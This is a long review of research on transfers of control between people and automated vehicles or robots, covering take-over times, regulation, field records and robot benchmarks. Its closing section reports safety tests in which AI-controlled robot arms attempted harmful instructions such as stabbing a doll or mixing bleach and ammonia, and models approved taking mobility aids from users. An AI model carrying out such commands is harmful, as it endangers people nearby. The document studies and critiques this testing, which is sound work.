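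Two ways of returning control can also produce the same take-over time but different driving. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes an experiment in which 30 drivers at 100 km/h had to change lanes around a stopped vehicle. In some runs the car returned control all at once, and in others the driver went back to shared control, in which the steering wheel physically guided the driver to stay in lane. With shared control, drivers swerved less and kept a larger distance behind the stopped vehicle, though they passed closer to its side. Take-over times and questionnaire answers did not differ, so those two measures alone would have shown no effect.

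Drivers may take much longer to steady the car than to make a first movement. The driving researcher Schwarz cites data suggesting that people in highly automated cars need about 15 seconds to resume control, and sometimes as long as 40 before the car is fully steady. An experiment that ends once the car has passed the obstacle would miss much of this recovery.

A driver's first steering movement does not show that they have understood the situation. Capallera, Angelini and colleagues report in *Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles* that researchers mostly measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation to ask questions or by having drivers rate their own awareness afterwards. The first method can't be used on a real road, and with the second, a driver who missed a motorcycle doesn't know to lower their rating. Of the 37 articles they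 analysed, only one presented an interface for measuring awareness.

The quality measures also have weaknesses. Radlmayr and co-workers, cited by Liang and colleagues, object that drivers often achieve a long, seemingly safe minimum time to collision by braking abruptly, which is unnatural and uncomfortable. Hard braking may also endanger the car behind, which the measure does not take into account. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of take-over outcomes in the literature but no accepted criterion for combining them. The choice of criterion can greatly change the conclusion. Wan and Wu, who wanted take-overs to be safe and efficient, found a 10-second budget acceptable, while Yin and Pan found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

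Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted take-over time} + \text{buffer}$$

In ten studies that recommended a budget and reported take-over times, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. On this evidence, most of a good time budget comes after the driver starts to act. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to get worse again if the budget is too long, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. The relationship between budget and outcomes is only qualitative so far, and they propose simulator experiments to measure it.

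The 6-second average buffer calls for caution because it partly reflects how long a budget researchers thought worth testing. Liang and colleagues' table lists eleven studies with recommended budgets, and eight of them recommended the longest budget they tested or a longer one. Researchers who tested 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, and those who tested up to 15 recommended 15.

### Slow drivers and missing drivers

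Crash risk depends on the slowest drivers, and averages can hide them. Suppose 95 of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and the other five take 9. The average is 2.8 seconds, so a 7-second budget looks generous, yet five cars hit the obstacle. If those five drivers never respond, they have no take-over times to include, so the average improves to 2.5 seconds even though the drivers did worse.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes failed to react and that leaving them out makes the average too low. Alexander Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes an experiment with adaptive cruise control, which regulates a car's speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. More than a third of the drivers did not regain control after the system failed.

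Small samples often miss the drivers who are slowest to take over control. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants, and a random sample of that size has an 18% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1%. For a car maker with a million customers, that 1% is 10,000 people.

Across the studies, the average take-over time and its standard deviation were closely correlated (r = 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to increase the variation between drivers. But Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They ask researchers to publish the time of every take-over. Testers should also report how many people never responded, and give the 95th or 99th percentile where the sample is large enough to estimate it.

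Almost all the data come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers who know they can't be hurt may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues cite records from four companies testing automated cars, which give an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. Part of this difference may be because company test drivers are paid to watch the road.

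### Timing the handover to the car

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured transfers of control from driver to car and from car to driver. Twenty-six people drove a simulated motorway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds a voice said either "automation available" or "please resume control", and the driver pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console. No obstacle was approaching, and the researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one drive the drivers read a magazine whenever the car was driving itself, and in another they did not.

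In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) then used much the same procedure with 12 drivers in a Tesla on English motorways. An experimenter in the back seat controlled the prompts, and a safety driver sat in front. The table gives the median time for each transfer, with the fastest and slowest in brackets.

| Transfer | Simulator, no reading | Simulator, reading | Tesla on the road |
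|---|---|---|---|
| Driver to car | 4.2 s (2.8–23.9) | 4.4 s (2.9–23.2) | 3.2 s (1.3–25.2) |
| Car to driver | 4.6 s (2.0–25.8) | 6.1 s (3.2–21.0) | 3.1 s (1.2–15.4) |

Reading slowed drivers by about 1.5 seconds when they took control back from the car but made no significant difference when they handed control to it. This is unsurprising, because people read only while the car was driving and so had no magazine to put down before handing over. The slowest handovers to the car took more than 20 seconds in both settings. Eriksson and Stanton are concerned that a driver could enter a lane reserved for automated vehicles and keep driving manually for a long time while the surrounding cars operate as if the automation had taken over.

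Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators are valid for comparing conditions, though not for predicting exact times. They base this on correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 between control-transfer times in the simulator and on the road. But different people drove in the two settings, and the researchers sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Two lists sorted this way nearly always correlate strongly. The correlations show that the two sets of times had similarly shaped distributions, but they can't show that a change that lengthens transfer times in a simulator would also lengthen them on the road. The on-road drivers, who drove Teslas, also had extra training and used a stalk beside the wheel instead of a touchscreen, which may partly explain their shorter times.

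These first measurements of a handover are useful, but they show how quickly people accept an offer of automation, not whether they should. A driver who waits 20 seconds may be confused by the controls or sensibly letting a lorry pass. The frequent prompts also gave people little time to lose track of the road, so the return times may underestimate how long someone who has been reading for an hour would need to take back control.

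Driving research has focused much more on how drivers take control back than on how they hand it over. All 129 studies in the meta-analysis concern the return of control to the driver, because Zhang and colleagues excluded other transfers. Eriksson's thesis reports that none of the 25 take-over papers in its review mentioned how long drivers take to switch automation on. Both reviews selected papers about take-overs, so they can't show that handovers are unstudied. Still, the two experiments that timed handovers had 38 drivers in total, and neither tested the decision to hand over control. Tanevska's survey covered that decision, but only in imagined cars.

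A simulator could test this fairly easily. The car would offer automation on several stretches of road, including some just before roadworks that the software can't handle, marked by signs that an attentive driver could read. The tester would measure over-delegation and under-delegation directly by counting how many drivers declined the bad offers and how many accepted the good ones.

### How the research entered rules and guidance

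ISO/TR 21959, *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving*, is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. The first of its two parts defines common concepts for describing drivers' state and performance, and the second covers the design of experiments on transitions. Liang and colleagues use the report's widely accepted definition of take-over time as the time from the start of the request to the start of manual driving.

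Researchers interpret even that definition differently. Some say manual driving starts at the first physical sign of readiness, such as hands on the wheel or a button press, while others, including Liang and colleagues, say it starts at the first deliberate steering or braking. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same guidance with the same driver and report times that differ by seconds. Drivers seem to take about as long to get physically ready in every scenario, so a test that stops timing at that point will probably miss most of the effect of a difficult situation.

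UN Regulation 157 is binding on manufacturers that seek approval under it. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without the driver's supervision. The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to return control and then issue a transition demand. It keeps driving while it waits, and within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning and add a vibration or other physical signal. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre.

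The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. A car covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds at the old limit and about 360 metres at the new one, so at the higher speed the system must detect situations it cannot handle from much further away, or drive for longer without human help.

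The ten seconds allowed by Regulation 157 is longer than the 7 seconds used in many experiments, and well above the average take-over time. Some drivers in Eriksson's studies would have taken longer, though they had no escalating alarm and no reason to hurry. In many experiments the car also hits the obstacle unless the driver acts, whereas a car that complies with the regulation has to attempt a safe stop. This makes slow drivers less likely to hit whatever prompted the demand, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is dangerous too. Take-over experiments for these systems should therefore continue through the minimum-risk manoeuvre and record what drivers do if they wake up or look up partway through.

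The regulation also sets conditions for handing control to the car. The system may start only on a suitable road and after a deliberate action by the driver, who must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. These conditions prevent some bad handovers, but they don't establish whether the driver knows what the car will do next or what the driver will need to do later.

In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) argue that meaningful human control is hard to achieve because take-over times range from 2 to 26 seconds, so a driver may formally hold control without being able to use it in time. A fallback manoeuvre reduces the danger, but someone must still be accountable for the decision to rely on a driver who needs 26 seconds to take over.

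### What carries over to other robots

Take-over experiments are easy to compare partly because every driver has roughly the same task, one licensed person sits at the controls, and distance and speed determine the time budget. Very little of this holds for a robot in a collapsed building, where the time budget may depend on an unpredictable, weakening radio link. In a hospital, the person closest to a care robot that needs help may be a patient who can't give it, so the tester would first have to establish who should respond.

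Many slow robots can stop and wait, so their time budget has no sharp cutoff. For the inspection robot at the blocked corridor, a tester would learn more by measuring how the harm from waiting grows with each minute than by counting late responses. A robot carrying a patient or holding a hot pan is more like a car, because stopping doesn't remove the danger.

Researchers have begun to apply the time budget to ships. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) investigates how long mariners need to gain situation awareness when they take control, and whether that time depends on their experience at sea, traffic, weather and fatigue. Timing awareness makes sense on a large ship because the ship responds so slowly that a mariner's first movement of the controls is little evidence of whether they have the situation under control.

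Calvert and colleagues describe ship operators using dynamic positioning, which holds a vessel in place automatically, who called their work "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the operators struggled to get an overview. Driving experiments usually leave out this difficulty by giving participants one clear request to take over. In a control room, a robot's request may be one of a dozen alarms, and the operator has to work out which machine needs help before taking over.

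Testers therefore shouldn't use the average of 2.72 seconds as a target for other robots. The procedure is more useful, because a tester can give operators of a wheelchair or an inspection robot an absorbing task, request help under several time budgets, and record when they look, when they first act and when the robot is moving steadily again. The tester needs to replace the outcome measures, for example with the closest distance to a bystander or the force of a contact, and decide in advance what counts as an effective action, since the right response to a robot arm in trouble may be to leave the controls alone.

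## Field studies and incident records of robots in use

People who use robots in museums and on public roads face real consequences, unlike participants in a simulator, and some use the robots long enough to change their minds about when to hand over control.

### Three weeks with a guide robot

Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, followed six people, five blind and one with low vision, who walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped robot. The user holds a handle, and the robot steers itself to the destination. The participants, aged 18 to 69, came once a week for three weeks, for about an hour each time, during opening hours.

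The robot always steered, so participants could only choose whether to let it talk to strangers for them. When something blocked the way, the robot stopped and a language model described the obstacle through a speaker around the participant's neck. The participant could wait, speak to bystanders, move the obstacle, or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or "Excuse me, please help me". The researchers staged some blockages with actors, suitcases and a baby stroller, without telling participants, and museum visitors caused the rest.

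The table shows how often participants left the talking to the robot when they decided to act.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| P2 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| P3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| P5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

Hata and colleagues give only percentages, which they describe as shares of all obstacle alerts. Their other figures fit only if the percentages are shares of the alerts that participants acted on, and the counts above follow from that reading. P1's fall from 57% to 12.5% is based on small counts, from four requests out of seven to one out of eight.

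A tester can't tell from a single session whether people speak for themselves out of habit or from a lasting preference. In the first session, P1, P5 and P6, half the group, together delegated one request out of 14 to the robot. Two weeks later, P5 delegated everything and P6 about half. P6 explained that in the first week she was so used to asking people to move that she hadn't thought of using the robot.

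Participants also learned when to leave the robot alone. P2 came to recognise its small back-and-forth movements as a search for a path, so she waited. In the second week, P1 acted on only seven of 29 alerts. Someone new to the robot might have intervened or assumed it had broken down.

Participants also delegated for reasons other than trust. Several said the robot's voice carried better in a noisy room, and P4 disliked asking strangers for help. Over the three weeks, participants agreed more strongly that the robot should do the asking, but their confidence in deciding what to do in difficult situations did not reliably rise. With six people, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

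Conditions also changed from week to week. Alerts rose from 67 in the first week to 140 in the third, the second week's routes were on another floor, and the staged obstacles changed each time. Some of the extra delegation may therefore reflect larger crowds rather than practice. Hata and colleagues defend the sample size by citing research that about five users reveal 75% of usability problems. That is a reasonable argument for using a small sample to find design faults, but not to estimate how often blind people would delegate or to establish the three personality types the paper describes.

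One fault left users with no practical way to take over when the robot stopped. In the third week, the robot repeatedly got stuck against a slanted wall that its sensors detected too late. Participants had to call for help, and the actors moved the robot by hand. Several participants said they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to move such a heavy machine.

### Drivers in their own cars

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), the largest recent study of partial automation on real roads, analyzes 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. All the cars used Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The recordings came from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that either drove the car or recorded what the factory system did. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and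 after the switch to manual driving.

About 60% of the takeovers accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or sign. Most of these drivers were probably doing something they had planned, so a raw count of takeovers would greatly exaggerate how often the automation performed poorly. Wang and Zhou excluded these cases and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle.

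Takeover time has no clear starting point here because Level 2 drivers often act without a request. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The median gap between that action and the system switching off was 0.08 seconds, since pressing the brake commonly switches it off. A log that recorded only the mode change would still show the wrong order of events in most cases.

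Danger often kept growing after the driver had taken over. In 2,031 cases the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the next five seconds than in the previous five. The reason is partly geometry. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ how much harder the driver brakes than the vehicle ahead, then

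$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Time to collision rises only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$, where $b$ is how much harder the driver brakes than the vehicle ahead, $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. With a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, time to collision is 5 seconds, and it falls unless the driver brakes more than 1 metre per second squared harder than the vehicle ahead. A falling time to collision therefore doesn't show that the driver took over badly, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on.

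There is some evidence that drivers intervened for good reasons. Wang and Zhou modelled how people braked after taking over, then compared the model with how the car had approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted, but this comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. Reviewers also examined 323 safety-critical cases of rapid closing. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's own record, appeared there late or did not match it.

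The drivers and the volunteers who contributed recordings chose to take part, and a few contributed far more than others. In one analysis, five of 182 drivers supplied about a quarter of the takeovers, though the result held without them. The clips can't show how many times per hour drivers take over, because calculating that rate also requires counting the hours in which nothing happened. They also don't show when drivers switch the system on or where they look.

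*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) used eye-tracking records from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles to check a model of how long drivers glance away from the road and into the car. The model predicted glances that were slightly too long with lane centring on and slightly too short with it off, so lane centring seems to have changed real glances less than predicted. The vehicles were used for test procedures and for employees' commuting and leisure trips. The records hold no information about the driver or the surroundings, so they can't show whether a long glance was safe because the road was empty, or whether the same person looked away more after six months.

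Measuring changes over months requires following the same drivers. MIT's AVT study is suited to this because it made long-term recordings of 122 participants over 511,000 miles, according to Wang and Zhou. A three-week museum study or a collection of 20-second clips can't show these changes.

### What a crash rate counts

A passenger who gets into a driverless taxi hands over control of the whole journey. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An injury crash is any crash in which someone involved was reportedly hurt, regardless of fault.

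The crash rate for human drivers comes from police records, which Waymo weights toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises this rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Records on this scale also make it possible to measure very rare events. Human drivers would be expected to have about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three.

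The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police than with human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The comparison is imperfect because the human average includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers, and because Waymo's cars tend to use slower streets, as Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Even so, the two analyses are good evidence that an average Waymo ride on city streets is safer than the same trip with an average human driver.

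Fleet-wide crash rates are much weaker evidence about a particular ride. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, changed its system and gradually resumed them from late July.

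The company says these November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not change its crash rate. The human figures also exclude freeways, so the 82% is not a comparison of freeway driving. A person who handed control to the car for a freeway trip through roadworks was relying on an ability that the 82% didn't measure.

Even if such incidents did cause crashes, the average crash rate might barely change. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and the car is 20 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would rise by only about 0.2%. A passenger deciding whether to take the freeway that day needs to know the crash rate near roadworks. Passengers can't learn this from their own rides either, because at about ten miles per ride, an injury crash happens roughly once in 150,000 rides.

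Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by versions no longer in use. The public can't calculate crash rates for other companies. The insurance researchers identified 89 comparable crashes involving Waymo and 50 involving its competitor Cruise, but only Waymo had volunteered its mileage, so nobody can tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

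### Counting the times a test driver steps in

California's public record of self-driving car tests seems closer to what a tester needs. Since 2014, companies testing these cars there have had to report each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The reports for the year to November 2025 cover more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

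Each of these disengagements is a return of control, and the mileage makes it possible to calculate a rate. But the requirement doesn't apply to cars operating under deployment permits, so the record leaves out many of the rides that matter most to the public. The DMV also warns against using the reports to compare companies. A company that tells its drivers to step in early, or tests on difficult streets, will report more disengagements than one that does neither, even if its software is better.

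In April 2026, California adopted rules that drop the requirement to file disengagement reports. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only when it responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car needs someone to drive it, on the spot or remotely.

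The new reports should be better for finding faults but worse for studying transfers of control, because they leave out cases where a test driver takes over from a car that is working as designed. In these cases, the driver has judged that the car can't handle the situation. The driver may be right, which means the car has reached a limit that its software didn't detect, or wrong, which is under-delegation. The old reports included both kinds of takeover but mixed them with routine interventions.

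### When the car asks someone elsewhere

A driverless car may have nobody on board who can help, so it contacts remote staff. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

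The car had stopped correctly, but it drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer. Scerri and colleagues could assume that the people their software consulted would answer correctly, but a fleet operator can't. No crash followed, so an injury-crash rate would not include this failure. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

It is hard to say who was in control. Waymo maintains that its remote staff advise the cars without steering or driving them, and that only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). On that account, the software drove throughout and never transferred control. But the decision that mattered passed from the software to a person and back, and a log that recorded only who was driving would not show this.

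*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, presents answers from seven companies about their remote staff. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the answers are informative. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. All said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin incident gives good reason to doubt this. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, so "remote assistance" can mean anything from answering a question to driving.

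Staff numbers put a rough upper limit on how much help Waymo's cars receive. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control*. That comes to at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time per ride, so agents can't be supervising most rides continuously. But if a typical request takes 30 seconds, they could still handle three on every ride. The actual number of requests could be far lower, and only the companies know it.

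Markey's report also lacks the delay figures a tester most needs, which are how long an agent takes to look at the scene, understand it and answer. Waymo disclosed average one-way transmission times of 150 milliseconds for its US agents and 250 for those overseas. A car at 35 miles per hour travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent's response may take much longer than the transmission.

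If a household or humanoid robot passed control to remote staff, the person who took over might also see into the home. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that mobile robots can collect information that fixed cameras and microphones can't. A resident who lets a robot fold the laundry has not necessarily agreed to a stranger looking around the bedroom. The robot should therefore announce the transfer beforehand and let the resident refuse.

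Users may not know about the remote staff. Reimer argues that companies should be more open about how much people do behind the scenes. Markey's office says the public is largely unaware of these workers, though it cites no survey. Testers could ask passengers after a ride whether anyone outside had helped the car, and check their answers against the company's log.

### What to record for each transfer

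The Austin incident is unusually well documented because a federal agency investigated it, but the preliminary account still lacks much of the information a tester would want.

| What a log should record | Austin, 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who was driving before and after | The car's software, both times |
| Who started the exchange, and why | The car, to check whether a school bus had active signals |
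| What the other party could see | Not stated |
| The answer and how long it took | "No"; the time is not stated |
| What happened next | The car passed the bus with its stop arms out; no crash |
| Why the person decided as they did | Not stated |
| How many similar questions staff answered, and how many wrongly | Not stated |

The last row matters most for judging the arrangement. An error rate of one answer in ten would be alarming, but one in a million might be better than the car could achieve alone.

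When a driver takes over, the log should record the time of the driver's first action as well as the time of the mode change, and recording should continue until the car is steady again. The log should also include the reason for the takeover, because otherwise braking to turn left can look like braking in alarm. Adding the reason later is unreliable. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals only 79% of the time.

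Missed transfers of control are harder to record than completed ones. They include offers of automation that a person declines, requests that nobody answers and moments when someone should have stepped in but didn't. The museum robot captured many of these because it announced every obstacle, which let researchers count the alerts that participants ignored as well as those they acted on. A car could similarly log every occasion when its software had low confidence in its reading of the scene ahead, whether or not anyone intervened. This log would miss cases in which the software had high confidence but was wrong, so a tester would need to look for those in a random sample of ordinary driving.

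Each entry should also include the software version and how often that person has used the robot before. Otherwise, if takeovers become rarer, a tester can't tell whether the robot has improved, the driver has learned its limits or the driver has stopped paying attention. A coded identifier would let researchers follow one person over months without knowing their name, although a record of someone's daily journeys can still reveal who they are.

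## Benchmarks that test the robot without human participants

Field records build up only after people have started relying on a robot, and by then its software may have changed. A benchmark lets a tester check each new version before people rely on it. A robot benchmark consists of fixed tasks, repeated attempts at each task (episodes) and a rule for scoring them.

### A humanoid with ten tasks

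The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a typical example, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, on 25 November 2026. Nine general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a washing machine.

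For each task, the model had five practice episodes and could save notes and code. It then attempted the task ten times. Each attempt had a different room, lighting and layout, and started from a fresh copy of the model's saved files. A full success scored 100 and partial progress scored less. The overall score is the average across all ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5 and 43 full successes.

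A tester can restore a robot's memory exactly, so practice from earlier runs doesn't affect later ones. Human studies can't avoid practice effects this way, and these confounded Chiou and colleagues' simulator results because participants couldn't unlearn their earlier runs. Other laboratories can also run the same scenes without recruiting anyone. According to Fakti's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*, evaluating one of the most expensive models on LADDER, a benchmark of household action sequences, takes nearly 2,000 trials and costs about $8,000, or roughly $4 a trial.

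Being able to repeat a test easily matters because a small number of episodes proves little. Astra succeeded on the abacus task ten times out of ten. A robot with a true success rate $p$ does that with probability $p^{10}$, which is still 2.8% when $p$ is 0.7, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a robot that fails three times in ten. NVIDIA gives a similar example. If a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 80.5% to 95.9%, and it takes 1,030 runs to narrow it to between 88.0% and 91.8%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. That many runs is practical in simulation, but hardly anyone could do them with human operators.

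### What the score describes

A benchmark score describes a whole system, including the robot's body and the software between the model and the motors. Anthropic found in 2026 that models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the benchmarking company Robocurve in which the model Astra used physical arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with modified software. The model was the same, so a person deciding whether to hand over control would need to know which control software the tester used.

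The choice of tasks can also decide the ranking. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks that Astra briefly led. Astra was poor at precise movements but did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. Astra's average of 71.0 in the humanoid test is likewise a poor guide to how well it does laundry. The average includes both the abacus task, which Astra did perfectly, and the laundry task, where no model had any items in the machine at the end.

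Success on short tasks also doesn't reliably predict success on long ones. In LADDER's hardest tests, which need eight to ten actions in a row, the best models succeed about a third of the time. If actions succeed independently, a robot that gets each one right 88.5% of the time would complete only about a third of nine-action tasks ($0.885^9 \approx 0.33$) and need human help with the rest. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released on 28 November 2026, shows that performance also depends heavily on the robot's body. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 whole workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café, when it controlled free-floating grippers. None of the nine models tested completed any workflow when they had to control a simulated robot with a real machine's arms and joint limits.

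### Competitions and planned failures

Robot competitions set fixed tasks for physical machines. Two European series, RoCKIn and the European Robotics League, use certified test beds where the organisers control the conditions. They test single functions, such as detecting a person, separately from complete tasks, such as fetching something for them.

Thoduka, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Robot Benchmarking and Benchmarking for Trustworthy Robots*, criticise competitions for mainly scoring whether the robot completes its task. Safety and fault tolerance affect the score only indirectly, for example through collision penalties, and a penalised robot can still score well. They propose testing in four stages, which they tried in the HEART-MET healthcare competition. Teams run their software on recorded data, then on a robot that the organisers operate in a distant laboratory. They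 then bring their own robot to a test bed to test single functions and, finally, a complete task. Recordings from the later stages become new test data for the first stage.

Their most useful addition is having people fail on purpose. In one test, the robot passes an object to a person, who may fail to reach out, fail to grasp the object or drop it. The test measures whether the object changes hands and, if not, whether the robot recognises why. The person may be standing, sitting or lying down, and has two possible behaviours at each of three stages (before, during and after the grasp). That makes 24 combinations for each object, so organisers can try only some of them.

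HEART-MET's recorded data also include blurred videos and gestures that the software has never learned, which show whether the software's confidence drops when it should. Similarly, an operator about to hand control to the inspection robot needs its navigation software to detect that the laser data have become unreliable before the robot hits something.

The third addition involves human participants. In the task where a robot fetches an item, the robot gets a technical score and a separate score for social acceptance, based on a questionnaire filled in by the person it serves. The questionnaire covers, for example, whether the robot announced its intentions or surprised the person. Thoduka and colleagues admit that a competition has little time for repeated trials and may struggle to find older adults or healthcare professionals to take part. They suggest showing videos to a larger audience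 later, but people watching a video are not handing control to the robot.

The proposal also includes a semi-autonomous task, in which a human operator performs one or more functions by remote control while the robot plans and does the rest. The task lets teams test how the parts of an unfinished robot work together. It was not designed to measure the transfers between operator and robot, but organisers could use it to record how long each transfer took and whether the robot then continued from the right step.

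### Harmful instructions

Safety benchmarks give a robot instructions it shouldn't follow. RoboHarm, which Robocurve published in September 2026, used a pair of real robot arms and five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a power bank in water, and mixing containers labelled bleach and ammonia. Each of three models received every instruction 20 times. Two were general-purpose language models, and the third, MolmoAct2, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Human reviewers judged each trial, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. The counts below, out of 100 trials per model, come from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

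| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

MolmoAct2 did the least harm, and Robocurve attributes its low completion rate to a lack of capability. The model can't refuse in words, and in 29 trials it neither refused nor attempted the task. A tester who counted only completed harm would rank it safest even though it wasn't cautious, and it might lose that rank as soon as its grip improved.

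All of Fable's refusals were on the doll task. Its instruction was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show whether the wording or the target led to the refusals. Each task had one fixed wording. Overheating arms ended 25 of the 300 trials, and Robocurve counted 22 of those as failed attempts, though excluding them changes the completion rates by less than three percentage points. A larger problem is that a robot that refused every instruction would get a perfect safety result on these five tasks. RoboHarm therefore needs to be read alongside a benchmark of ordinary work, such as Robocurve's StationeryBench, on which MolmoAct2 completed none of 100 trials.

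Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, reports that every language model in an earlier study failed the safety tests. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user.

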